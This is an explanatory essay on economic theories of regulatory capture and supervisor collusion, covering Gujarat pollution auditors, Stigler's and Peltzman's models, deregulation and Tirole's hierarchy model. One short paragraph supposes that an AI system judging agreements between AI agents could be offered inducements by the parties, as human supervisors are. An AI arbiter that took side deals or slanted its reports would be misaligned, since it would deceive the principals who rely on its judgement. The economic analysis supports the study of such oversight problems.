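# Regulatory capture and supervisor collusion: the economic theories and what they imply for AI arbiters

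## Why a hired watcher may side with the watched

Regulatory capture is the steady shift of a regulator, or any other enforcer, toward serving the interests of those it oversees. Supervisor collusion is an explicit or tacit agreement between an inspector and the inspected party to manipulate what the inspector's employer learns. Economists began building formal theories of both in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with public utilities and other regulated industries in mind. These theories start from an everyday arrangement in which someone hires a watcher to monitor conduct they cannot monitor themselves, and the watched party has something to offer the watcher.

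Textile mills in the Indian state of Gujarat have this kind of arrangement with their pollution auditors. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly environmental audit. The mill chooses and pays a certified audit firm, whose report goes to both the mill and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A reported breach can lead to a fine or closure, so the mill wants a favorable report and can look for an auditor known to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and estimated that a proper audit of a textile mill costs around 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably filing numbers without taking all the samples. Those numbers tended to be just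 below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher.

Economists call the board the *principal*, the party that needs the supervision and cannot do it itself. The audit firm is the *supervisor*, which observes and reports, and the mill is the *agent*, the party under supervision. (An agent in this sense need not work for the principal.) One body can hold two of these roles. The board is the auditor's principal, but to the legislature that gave it its powers, or to people living downstream of the mill, it is itself a supervisor, and the mills have good reason to win it over too. Most of the writing on regulatory capture concerns regulators in this second role.

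### Why three parties are harder than two

The board hires help because it lacks the time and staff to audit the roughly 20,000 plants it is responsible for. For each audit, a team of four with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology spends about a day on site in each of three seasons and tests air and water samples in a laboratory. The board has its own inspectors, but the High Court of Gujarat introduced the private auditors because it thought the board's inspections were failing to enforce the standards.

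A principal also lacks knowledge, and more staff would not fully supply it. A mill's managers know what it would cost to run cleaner and how hard they have tried, while an outsider sees only the accounts and the effluent. A supervisor who spends time inside the plant can learn some of what the managers know. That makes the supervisor's report worth paying for, but it is also why the mill may want to influence it.

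With two parties, the principal has to worry about whether the mill will tell the truth. Adding a supervisor creates the risk that the supervisor and the mill will collude. Suppose the board offers the auditor a bonus of 50,000 rupees for every breach it proves, and each proven breach costs the mill 2 million rupees. The bonus would get the auditor to report what it finds if the mill offered nothing, but the mill can pay many times as much for silence and still come out ahead. The bonus fails because the board set it to overcome the auditor's laziness or indifference, without considering what the mill could pay.

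Private revisions of a contract also work differently once there are three parties. When only the board and the mill have a contract, the board must agree to any change and will refuse one that leaves it worse off. But an auditor and the mill can change the combined effect of their two contracts without asking the board, which bears the loss. Jean Tirole first analyzed this problem formally, using game theory, in 1986.

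### The vocabulary, on one example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose the board wants every mill to run a treatment plant and offers a yearly grant for it. Running the plant costs some mills 1 million rupees and others 3 million, and only the mill knows its own cost. To get every mill to take part, the board has to offer 3 million. A low-cost mill then claims to be a high-cost one, spends 1 million and keeps 2 million. That money is its *information rent*, the profit an agent keeps because it knows something the principal does not.

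The board cannot eliminate the rent by asking mills to be honest, because it faces an *incentive constraint*: if a scheme depends on someone telling the truth, doing so must leave them at least as well off as their best available lie. A low-cost mill that can gain 2 million by exaggerating its costs will disclose them only if it also gains 2 million by doing so. Refunding each mill's actual costs would eliminate the rent, but also any reason to keep those costs down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background paper for his prize, puts this trade-off at the centre of the modern theory of regulation, in which a regulator accepts some rent to preserve the effort to cut costs.

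Now the board hires an auditor who can find out a mill's real costs. A high-cost mill has no objection to an honest report, but for a low-cost mill an honest report cuts the grant from 3 million to 1 million. The 2 million it would lose is the *stake*, which is what the agent gains if the supervisor hides or changes its report, and so the most the agent would pay for that. Here the stake equals the rent. In the real audit scheme, the stake is the penalty that a polluting mill escapes, and the board does impose penalties. Duflo and colleagues matched 8,627 of the board's inspections between 2008 and 2011 with 4,269 later actions against plants, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off the electricity.

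A *side contract* is a hidden deal in which the agent rewards the supervisor for its report. The mill might promise the supervisor next year's audit in return for a favourable reading this year. The reward need not be cash. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses "bribe" as shorthand for any compensation or favour, such as a lucrative job.

Favours in kind are usually worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. A mill that puts the auditor's nephew on its payroll may spend 1 million rupees on a favour the auditor values at 600,000. The share lost, here 40 percent, is the *transfer cost*, and it helps the principal. Out of a stake of 2 million, at most 1.2 million can reach the auditor, so the board can defeat the deal by making honesty worth 1.2 million to the auditor instead of the full 2 million. A contract is *collusion-proof* if the supervisor and the agent cannot jointly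 gain from any side contract.

How much room the auditor has to lie depends on the evidence. *Hard information* is evidence that the supervisor can hide but cannot forge, such as a sealed sample signed by a laboratory. *Soft information* is a report that nobody else can check, such as the auditor's opinion that the mill's managers take pollution seriously. Whether information is hard or soft depends partly on what the principal does. A pollution reading looks hard, but it is soft if no one repeats the measurement, and the board's review of the audits it received was mostly a formality.

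*Risk aversion* is the preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average. Without it, the board could prevent collusion by selling the auditor the whole grant scheme for a fixed fee and letting it keep whatever it did not have to pay to mills. The auditor would then gain nothing by hiding a mill's low costs, because hiding them would cost it 2 million and the mill would never pay more than 2 million for the favour. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, conclude that the principal would choose this arrangement if the supervisor cared only about averages. But a cautious auditor might draw a district full of high-cost mills and lose heavily, so it will want a large premium for carrying that risk. The best contract then has to balance the supervisor's incentive to speak up against its wish for insurance. In their model,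 the frictions that hamper a side deal vary with the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision, whereas in the example of the nephew they are a fixed percentage.

### Capture, collusion and their look-alikes

A misleading report can come about in several ways, and the remedies differ, so the labels are worth some care.

Collusion requires an agreement but can involve just one report, whereas capture must persist. Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* quotes a 2014 definition by Carpenter and Moss, under which regulation must turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's "consistently or repeatedly", and must do so through the industry's own intent or action. A single bought inspection therefore does not qualify. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences classes capture as an example of collusion in hierarchies, which fits models where every favour is given in exchange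 for something but is probably too narrow to describe real agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor may favour the client for years without making a deal with anyone. For this reason, "capture" here means an enforcer's persistent shift toward the interests of those it watches, however it comes about, and "collusion" means only the cases that rest on an agreement.

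Honest error would not produce a cluster of readings just under the legal limit, like the one in Gujarat. An auditor with poor technique will sometimes report too much pollution and sometimes too little. A badly calibrated meter can lower every reading, but it does so in plants far from the limit as well as in plants close to it. Readings cluster just under the limit only if someone has the limit in mind when recording them, though this does not prove a deal in any particular plant.

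Laziness is harder to tell apart from collusion. An auditor that invents its readings to save on laboratory fees cheats the board, but the plant may have no part in it. In principle this problem involves only the board and the auditor, and proof that the auditor took the samples would largely solve it. In practice laziness and collusion can encourage each other. If the plant and the auditor agree on a report's contents beforehand, sampling is a waste of money, and an auditor who skips it can offer the lowest price. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor for a false report from paying it earlier not to look. To the principal, a supervisor paid not to look seems much like an idle one, since both find nothing. In the model, the principal can ignore these earlier deals when supervision is likely to turn up information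 cheaply. Gujarat's auditors, who had 40,000 rupees of work to avoid, were not obviously in that position.

In extortion, the supervisor demands payment under threat of a false or needlessly harmful report, and a mill that has done nothing wrong may pay. A mill that can dismiss its auditor is fairly safe from this. The threat has more force when an outside authority assigns the auditor, unless the authority also fixes the fee. The mill pays the auditor in both bribery and extortion, but the effects on its behaviour differ. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010) point out in *Bribery versus extortion* that a bribe acts as a penalty for bad behaviour, because the polluter escapes the fine but has to pay the auditor. Extortion falls on agents who behaved well, and so weakens their reason to behave well. Deterring bribery can also make extortion easier, because a reward for reporting breaches makes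 the auditor more expensive to bribe but also makes the threat of an invented breach more believable.

### Two questions

One question in these theories is who wins control of an enforcer. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that regulation may end up serving the producers it is supposed to restrain. Applied to Gujarat, his question is why the rules let mills choose their own auditors, and which groups had the organisation and money to keep those rules in place.

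The other question is what a principal should do if it expects that its supervisor can be bought. It can pay the supervisor more, for example, or reduce what is at stake. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of producers gaining protection leads to low-powered incentives, under which a regulated firm keeps only a small part of what its extra effort saves. This reduces efficiency somewhat, but the firm has less rent to protect and so less reason to buy the regulator.

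*Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, takes up the two questions in this order and describes the three-party model as a way to explain what happens inside the "black box" of influence, which the older approach had left unexplained. The two approaches don't fit together perfectly, because advice to a principal is useful only if the principal wants honest supervision and can redesign the contract, and Stigler's theory gives reasons to doubt that a legislature will meet those conditions. Laffont and Tirole partly connect the approaches. In their model, an interest group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, and they measure the inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. Who wins control therefore depends partly on who knows what, and the problem of the mill and its auditor also began with a difference in knowledge.

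Agreements between AI agents, software systems that act and bargain on someone's behalf, raise the same two questions, because someone must judge whether the parties kept their agreement. That judge, whether a person, a company or another AI system, is a supervisor in the sense used here, and the parties may have a lot to offer it.

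## Stigler and the market for regulation

Until about 1970, most economists would have explained the rule that lets a Gujarati mill choose its own auditor as a government's attempt to correct a market failure, such as monopoly or pollution. By then, some evidence already cast doubt on this view. George Stigler and Claire Friedland had studied American electricity regulation in the early 1960s and found no sign that it lowered prices for consumers. *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, credits this result with inspiring Stigler's later theory. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily, 1989) describes a wider pattern in which regulation raised prices in industries with many small competitors, such as trucking, and did little to hold down monopoly prices.

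Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and gets it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He explained this as a market in which a political party sells the industry some use of the state's power to coerce. He treated regulation that plainly hurts an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as an exception that he could explain in the same way.

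### What an industry can buy

A government can tax firms and households, and it can tell them what to do without their consent. Stigler listed four uses of these powers that an industry would want. The obvious one is a cash subsidy. American airlines, for example, had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, even when they carried no mail. An industry may also want the state to keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes for its product (as butter producers want done to margarine), or fix prices.

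Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1945 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously. Thousands of truckers applied for new certificates every year.

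An industry prefers a quota or a licence to cash, even when it is more wasteful, because it keeps other firms out. Cash attracts newcomers, and the existing firms would have to share it with them. American limits on oil imports, for example, cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year or more. By Stigler's reckoning, the refiners would have been just as happy with 2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with new entrants.

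The regulation an industry obtains always differs somewhat from what a private cartel would choose. Small firms have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output, so they get more than their share of the benefits. For example, the smallest refiners received import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Hearings and delays also cost money, and outsiders get a say in decisions such as whether a railway can close an unprofitable line.

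### Why ten firms can beat ten million consumers

Suppose a rule would raise the profits of 10 firms by 1 million dollars each and cost 10 million consumers 2 dollars each. The firms would gain 10 million dollars in total and the consumers would lose 20 million. Informed voters would overwhelmingly reject the rule in a referendum, but there won't be one. To oppose the rule, a consumer would have to learn that the bill exists, work out what it would cost her and find out how her representative plans to vote. That would take an evening, which is worth more to her than 2 dollars. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. Each firm stands to gain 1 million dollars, so it can easily afford a lawyer to read the bill.

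People who do know about the rule still have to act together. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson explained that this is difficult for large groups because everyone shares in the benefit of a successful campaign, including those who gave nothing, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. Sam Peltzman, who did much to develop the theory, writes in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues that Stigler concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers will usually handle this problem better than a mass of consumers. In the example, if lobbying for the rule costs 600,000 dollars, one of the ten firms can pay the whole bill and still come out 400,000 dollars ahead. To raise the same sum against the rule, 600,000 consumers would have to give a dollar each, knowing that no single dollar would decide the outcome.

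Both the small number of firms and the large stake per firm matter here. Ten thousand firms gaining 1,000 dollars each would have the same 10 million dollars at stake, but no single firm could profitably pay for the campaign, and each would be tempted to free-ride, as consumers are. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He called it only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying, and he supposed that in an industry with very many members, such as farming, the political party does the organising.

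The political party selling regulation needs votes and resources. An industry can provide campaign money, volunteers, and jobs for loyal party members. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because any business can hire a legislator's law firm without appearing to bribe the legislator, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor. Competition between parties limits the price, since an industry can help elect another party if one charges too much.

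Stigler argued that an honest representative who refuses all such deals and runs on that record will be at a disadvantage. If she turns down ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging, while the voters she has protected have no common cause. The people who object to oil quotas are not the people who object to farm subsidies, and most of them feel mildly about both. Politicians respond to strong preferences, even those of small minorities, and mostly miss weak ones. Stigler added that anything that makes it easier for citizens to inform themselves should weaken this effect, which is relevant to the later discussion of airlines.

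### Trucks and licences

Stigler tested the argument on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, because farmers were powerful. He also expected higher limits where the railways' average haul was long, because trucks competed mainly on short routes and so threatened those railways less. He included the share of highways with a high-quality surface to represent the public's interest in preventing road damage.

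For four-wheel trucks, across 48 states, all three variables were related to the limits as he expected and together accounted for about half of the variation. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and the estimate for road quality was barely larger than its standard error (a *t*-value of 1.15, where about 2 is the usual threshold), although he describes all three variables as statistically significant.

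The licensing test did worse. For 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, Stigler tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it made up more of the workforce and if more of its members lived in large cities, where organising is easier. More than half of the estimates were not significant, and for embalmers the two variables explained under 1 percent of the variation. When he pooled all the occupations, only city concentration mattered. He blamed much of the disappointment on crude data and acknowledged that the results were not robust. A comparison across occupations supported him more. In the 1960 census figures, licensed professions earned 8,741 dollars on average, against 5,768 for unlicensed ones. But licensing is supposed to raise incomes, so the gap could be its effect. Stigler assumed that the licensed professions were richer before they were licensed.

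Even the better results have other explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a state that cared only about safety might produce the same correlation. Similarly, if licences protect customers who cannot judge quality, a sensible state would license first where an occupation is large and urban, because more customers stand to benefit.

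In the trucking case, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway between them. A truck does the same damage to the road either way, so the difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. This is much better evidence of railway influence than the regressions are, though it comes from only two states.

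### Why the industry does not take everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, formalized Stigler's argument mathematically and found that the regulated price should usually be lower than the monopoly price, which is the price to expect if the regulator served only the industry.

He began with a politician who has to choose how many people to favour. If *N* people can vote and the politician favours *n* of them, the majority is

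*M* = *n* · *f* − (*N* − *n*) · *h*

where *f* is the net probability that someone who gains gives support and *h* the net probability that someone who pays gives opposition. Favouring more people adds possible supporters but leaves less for each, so *f* falls. Poor information keeps the winning group small on both sides of the equation: gains have to be large for people to notice them, and thinly spread losses go unnoticed. But one of Stigler's claims turned out to be shakier than it looked. A higher cost of organising supporters does not necessarily shrink the winning group, because it also leaves less money for lobbying the losers, and a smaller lobbying budget works best on fewer losers.

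For an industry with a regulated price, Peltzman wrote political support as *M*(*p*, *π*), which falls as the price *p* rises, because consumers are annoyed, and rises with industry profit *π*. Profit in turn depends on the price. The politician does best where

(support gained per dollar of profit) × (extra profit from a slightly higher price) = support lost from that higher price.

The monopoly price maximizes profit, so a slightly higher price brings no extra profit and the left side of the equation is zero. Consumers still object, so the politician gains by cutting the price a little. At the competitive price, the politician usually gains by raising it a little, because a small increase brings the industry substantial profit and loses few votes. The price settles between the two unless one side does not react at all.

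Suppose, for example, that consumers buy 100 − *p* units of a good at price *p*, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competition would bring the price down to 20 and profit to zero, while a monopolist would charge 60 and earn 1,600. Now suppose a politician sets the price, and each 1 of industry profit wins one unit of support while each increase of 1 in the price loses 40. Raising the price from 39 to 40 adds 41 to profit, for a net gain of one unit of support. Raising it from 40 to 41 adds only 39, for a net loss of one, so the politician stops at 40, where the industry earns 1,200, three quarters of the monopoly profit.

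In this market the politician gains as much by raising the price from 20 to 40 as by lowering it from 60 to 40, and gains nothing if it is already at 40. Peltzman used this kind of reasoning to explain why governments regulate both near-monopolies, like telephones and railways, and crowded trades, like taxis and barbers, while often leaving the industries in between alone. He conceded that this reasoning does not explain why governments leave so much of retailing and manufacturing unregulated. Politicians will also split consumers into groups and give some of them cheap service at the expense of others, which helps explain why American regulators made railways run loss-making passenger trains. Regulation should favor producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom.

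Gary Becker, also at Chicago, added in 1983 that waste itself restrains interest groups. In Baily's summary, each further price rise destroys more value, so the losers' resistance grows faster than the winners' gain. In the same invented market, when the price rises from 20 to 40, consumers lose 1,400 and the firms gain 1,200, or about 1.17 lost for every 1 gained. When it rises from 40 to 60, consumers lose another 1,000 and the firms gain only 400 more, or 2.50 lost for every 1 gained. At some point the losers will fight back even if they are badly organised.

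Becker's argument also supports part of the older view. If a market is already failing, regulation can repair some of the damage while it enriches the industry, so the losers have less reason to resist. Regulation should then be more common where markets fail, as it would be under a public-spirited government. The two accounts are therefore hard to tell apart by looking at which industries governments regulate. A case where regulation ended would be a better test.

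### The deregulation problem

Such cases soon appeared. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States abolished or cut back controls over prices and entry in airlines, trucking, railways and several other industries. If the regulated firms had obtained these rules for their own benefit, as Stigler argued, his theory must also explain why they lost them.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, replied that the theory allows for deregulation if the rents have run out. Baily describes how he tested this industry by industry. Railways fit the theory well. Competition from trucks had eroded their gains until, by the early 1970s, regulation was costing them money, and they supported ending it. He counted the airlines as a fit too. Until the late 1960s, regulation had been worth about 10 percent of revenue to the companies and their employees.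 But airlines that could not compete on price added flights instead, and the cost of flying empty seats used up the value of their licences, which were still scarce. The share of seats they filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s.

Trucking did not fit the theory. By the estimates he used, regulation gave unionised truckers a wage premium of more than 30 percent, and the premium was still growing when deregulation came. The trucking companies were doing less well than their workers, but he did not think that was enough to reconcile the case with the theory. He judged that the older view worked better for long-distance telephone service, because microwave transmission had removed the natural monopoly that justified regulation.

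Peltzman's discussants Roger Noll and Michael Levine disputed some of the successes, arguing that the payoff to regulation in airlines was rising when deregulation came and that railways had been losing money for years before their regulation changed. A later account, *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, credits the theory with explaining railways and air cargo, where the firms wanted deregulation, but not passenger airlines or trucking. The railways are therefore a fairly secure success for the theory, trucking is a failure by Peltzman's own assessment, and the verdict on airlines depends on whose estimate of the rents one accepts.

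Trucking also raises doubts about Becker's limit. In *Regulatory Disequilibrium and Inefficiency*, Benson (2002) used the industry's history to argue that regulation keeps changing and never settles into the efficient balance the Chicago economists described. He also argued that competition for favours wastes more than they thought.

McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* recounts a rival explanation by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in which the industry had captured its regulators and politicians then used hearings and congressional oversight to expose them. Economists supplied arguments, and reformers such as Alfred Kahn, who became head of the Civil Aeronautics Board, took over the agencies. This is less damaging to Stigler's theory than it first appears, since public hearings make it easier for voters to get information, but he did not foresee that anyone would have a reason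 to hold such hearings.

In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls working on transport reform in the Nixon White House in 1971, when Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the staff to drop it. Nearly every member of Congress had truckers and a branch of their union back home, and they were lobbying hard. A few years later, as president, Ford told his economic advisers to make transport deregulation their highest priority, and within five years Congress had passed everything on the 1971 list. Peltzman's explanation is that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and that rescuing bankrupt railways had become expensive. This is plausible, but it was made after the fact. A theory that can be defended by citing shrinking rents in one case and changing politics in the next will fit most outcomes, and Peltzman writes that economists still lack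 a good theory of how regulation begins and ends.

### How much of "as a rule" survives

Industries often fight new regulation, as they did with American labour law in the 1930s and the environmental and consumer rules of the 1970s. Carrigan and Coglianese think this record is enough to refute any claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". They also think it unfair to hold Stigler to that phrase, because his article also says that large industries do not always get what they want. His evidence covered only two kinds of state law, so it could not have shown how common capture is.

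A narrower claim has held up better. In the essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman writes that industries often oppose the creation of a regulator, but once the agency exists they are heard in nearly everything it does. Gujarat's audit scheme looks like an example. A court imposed it, presumably not at the mills' request, but the mills choose and pay the auditors.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving that an agency has been captured. They define capture as a shift away from the public interest, so an accuser must say what that interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict, and then show that policy moved away from it. The accuser also needs evidence that the industry wanted the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

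Stigler's regressions fall far short of this standard. They include no independent measure of what the public needed and no record of what the railways or the barbers did. High profits are not enough to show capture either, because in Peltzman's model a politician shares growing gains between firms and customers, so the most profitable regulated firms may be the ones with the lowest prices. Lenient treatment can also be innocent. Carrigan and Coglianese give the example of an agency that inspects long-established firms less often because they have kept the rules for years. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, even if it looks like favouritism to a newcomer.

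Requiring proof of intent can miss some capture. Lobbying usually leaves a trail, but a well-hidden side contract leaves very little, so the most carefully corrupted agency could pass the test. An auditor who has drifted toward a client's point of view without any prompting would pass too. The strict standard makes sense for someone accusing a named regulator, but a principal deciding how to hire and pay a supervisor cannot wait for that kind of proof and has good reason to plan for capture in the broader sense, whatever causes it.

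For that purpose, Stigler's account has a large gap because it contains almost nothing about the regulator. Carrigan and Coglianese object that he treated legislators and officials as one group, although they face different incentives. An inspector doesn't need votes as a legislator does, and may care more about promotion, a quiet life or the agency's mission. Peltzman assumed that regulators pursue votes because voters judge politicians by the people they appoint. He left out any direct benefit to the regulator, such as a later job in the industry. Studies of the "revolving door" between agencies and firms try to measure that benefit. Laffont and Tirole object that a model of supply and demand also leaves out the information that the firm has and the legislature lacks, without which an official would have nothing to hide.

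Stigler ended his article by mocking economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. He compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that reformers could get a different commission only by changing its political support and rewarding the commissioners on some basis other than their services to the carriers. He did not specify that basis, or how large the reward would need to be when the carriers can offer their own.

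## Tirole's model of collusion in a hierarchy

Jean Tirole's 1986 model can be used to calculate how much a supervisor must earn for resisting the agent's offers. It grew out of Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper whose examples of supervisors included regulators, foremen who watch workers, officials who watch defence contractors and professors who recommend their doctoral students. Tirole drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied an accounting office in Paris and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers, so management had trouble learning anything from the foremen.

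### Four states

In the 1986 model, the agent's work brings the principal a profit of

*x* = θ + *e*

where *e* is the agent's effort and θ is its productivity, which covers everything that affects the result but that the agent did not choose, such as the condition of the machines. Productivity is either high or low. Effort costs the agent *g*(*e*), measured in money, and each further unit costs more than the one before. An agent with a wage of *W* therefore gains *W* − *g*(*e*). The supervisor earns a wage *S* and produces nothing itself, and the principal keeps *x* − *S* − *W*.

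All three sign the contract before anyone knows whether productivity will be high or low. The agent then learns the productivity and chooses its effort. The supervisor either learns it too, with evidence to prove it, or learns nothing, and the agent knows which. The evidence is hard, so the supervisor can hide it but not forge it. The principal sees only the profit and the supervisor's report. The supervisor and the agent dislike risk, while the principal cares only about its average payoff.

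This gives four possible states. In the invented figures below, productivity is either 100 or 220, and effort costs *e*²/400. Effort is worthwhile up to 200 units, because any further unit would cost the agent more than the 1 it adds to profit. The wages are those a principal might set if it could rely on the supervisor to be honest.

| State | Productivity | Supervisor sees | Effort | Profit | Agent's wage | Agent's gain after effort |
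|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | the truth | 200 | 300 | 160 | 60 |
| 2 | low | nothing | 160 | 260 | 104 | 40 |
| 3 | high | nothing | 200 | 420 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | high | the truth | 200 | 420 | 160 | 60 |

### When the supervisor cannot be bribed

If side deals are impossible, the principal can get honest reports by paying the supervisor the same wage, say 50, whatever it reports. The supervisor then has no reason to hide anything. A fixed wage also carries no risk, so the supervisor accepts the lowest wage that would attract anyone to the job. Tirole adds that if indifference seems too weak a basis for honesty, a tiny bonus for bad news is enough. The principal in effect sees whatever the supervisor sees, so the three-party problem reduces to the familiar one between principal and agent.

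That problem remains in states 2 and 3, where the supervisor has found nothing. An agent with high productivity can pass for an unlucky one by producing a profit of only 260. This takes 40 units of effort instead of the 160 an unlucky agent needs. The effort costs the agent 4, so it keeps 100 of the 104 wage. To get the full 420 from this agent, the principal has to leave it the same 100 after the cost of its effort, so it pays a wage of 200. In state 3 the principal knows that productivity is high, because no unlucky agent would produce 420. It still pays the extra money because the agent could have produced 260 without anyone being able to prove that it was slacking.

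The principal also asks for less effort in state 2 than would otherwise be worthwhile, because this makes it less attractive for an agent with high productivity to pretend to have low productivity. If the principal asked for 200 units of effort in state 2 and raised the wage to 140 to leave the agent's gain unchanged, an agent with high productivity could pretend to be in that state, exert only 80 units of effort and gain 124.

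In states 1 and 4 the supervisor's evidence rules out the trick. The principal can therefore ask for the efficient effort and give the agent the same gain of 60 whether its productivity is high or low, which suits a risk-averse agent.

### What goes wrong in state 4

States 3 and 4 have the same productivity, effort and profit, and differ only in the supervisor's report. If the supervisor says it found nothing, the agent is paid 200 instead of 160 for a profit of 420, so the agent will pay up to 40 for silence. A fixed wage kept the supervisor honest before, but now the supervisor would accept almost any bribe because it loses nothing by staying silent.

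This problem does not arise in state 1. An agent with low productivity gains 60 if the supervisor proves that productivity is low and only 40 otherwise, so the agent wants the supervisor to reveal the evidence.

To stop the deal in state 4, the principal has to make sure that the supervisor and the agent together do at least as well by disclosing as by staying silent. With the state as a subscript, the condition is

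*S*₄ + *W*₄ − *g*(*e*₄) ≥ *S*₃ + *W*₃ − *g*(*e*₃).

The left side is what the pair gets if the supervisor discloses the evidence, and the right side is what it gets if the supervisor hides the evidence and the principal pays as if state 3 had occurred. This *coalition constraint* concerns only the pair's total, because the two can use a side payment to divide any gain as they like. Effort is the same in both states, so its cost cancels out of the comparison. The agent gets 100 if the supervisor stays silent and 60 if the supervisor discloses, so the condition becomes *S*₄ + 60 ≥ *S*₃ + 100. The supervisor therefore has to earn at least 40 more for disclosing high productivity than for reporting nothing.

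The principal can offset the bonus of 40 by lowering the supervisor's wage in the other states. Suppose the four states are equally likely and the principal pays 80 in state 4 and 40 in the other three. The average is still 50, so a supervisor that cared only about averages would accept. A cautious supervisor would want extra pay for the risk. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its income, the principal has to pay about 81.3 in state 4 and 41.3 elsewhere, for an average of 51.3. Preventing collusion then costs the principal only 1.3 on average. The cost would be larger if the supervisor were more cautious, or if the law or a union prevented the principal from ever paying the supervisor less than 50. With that wage floor, the principal would have to pay the bonus of 40 on top of the old wage, at an average cost of 10.

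In Tirole's full solution, the principal closes the gap by paying the supervisor more in state 4 and letting the agent keep somewhat more there too. The supervisor earns the most in state 4, less in state 1, and the least in states 2 and 3, when it has no evidence to report. Its wage must also be no higher in state 2 than in state 3. Otherwise the supervisor and agent could gain by having a highly productive agent reduce its effort and pass for a less productive one.

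The colluders do not necessarily profit from colluding. Tirole points out that a principal who expects a coalition will set the official wages so that both parties only just accept the job, counting whatever they can get from each other. The principal loses, because it has to give up some of the supervisor's information or pay more to get it.

The cost also depends on state 4 occurring. In Tirole's model productivity is a matter of luck, so the principal regularly has to pay the bonus for disclosing it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor that monitors effort instead, and found that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the evidence is hard. This is plausibly because a large reward for catching a shirker keeps the agent working, so the principal seldom or never has to pay it. A principal who can choose what the supervisor monitors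 may therefore do better to have it check the agent's effort rather than the difficulty of the agent's job.

### Why the supervisor sides with the agent

The principal pays the supervisor too, but Tirole argues that the agent can secure the supervisor's loyalty more easily because it is better able to hold the supervisor to a bargain. The agent knows how hard it worked, so it can tell at once whether the supervisor covered for it. The principal hired the supervisor because it cannot observe the agent's effort, and it may need many reports to judge whether the supervisor is on its side. The agent has also often worked with the supervisor for longer than the principal has.

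Tirole applied this to publicly owned firms. He described them as having one more layer than private firms, because consumers, their real owners, leave supervision to politicians and officials. Consumers usually know very little about what such a firm could achieve and have little incentive to find out, for the reasons Olson gave. The firm's employees know a great deal about it, and they can reward a lenient government with votes or by not striking. Tirole hoped this kind of work would eventually supply the foundations that the theory of regulatory capture lacked.

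In Tirole's model, it makes no difference whether the principal pays the agent directly or pays the supervisor and lets it pay the agent, because the supervisor and agent can undo either arrangement with a side payment. The principal benefits from being able to see and restrict the payments between them. American procurement rules limited the terms on which defence contractors could hire subcontractors, although Tirole concedes that these rules may have had another purpose, such as getting the contractors to supervise more carefully.

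### The equivalence principle

Tirole showed that in his model, a principal who tolerates some bribery never does better than with the best contract that prevents it, even if prevention is expensive.

Suppose the principal keeps the supervisor's fixed wage of 50 and lets the deal in state 4 go ahead. The supervisor reports nothing, and the agent collects 200 and pays the supervisor 25. The supervisor then has 75 and the agent has 175. But the principal could instead write a contract that pays them these same amounts when profit is 420 and the supervisor discloses proof of high productivity. The supervisor would then disclose the proof, neither party could gain from a side deal, and the principal would still pay out 250.

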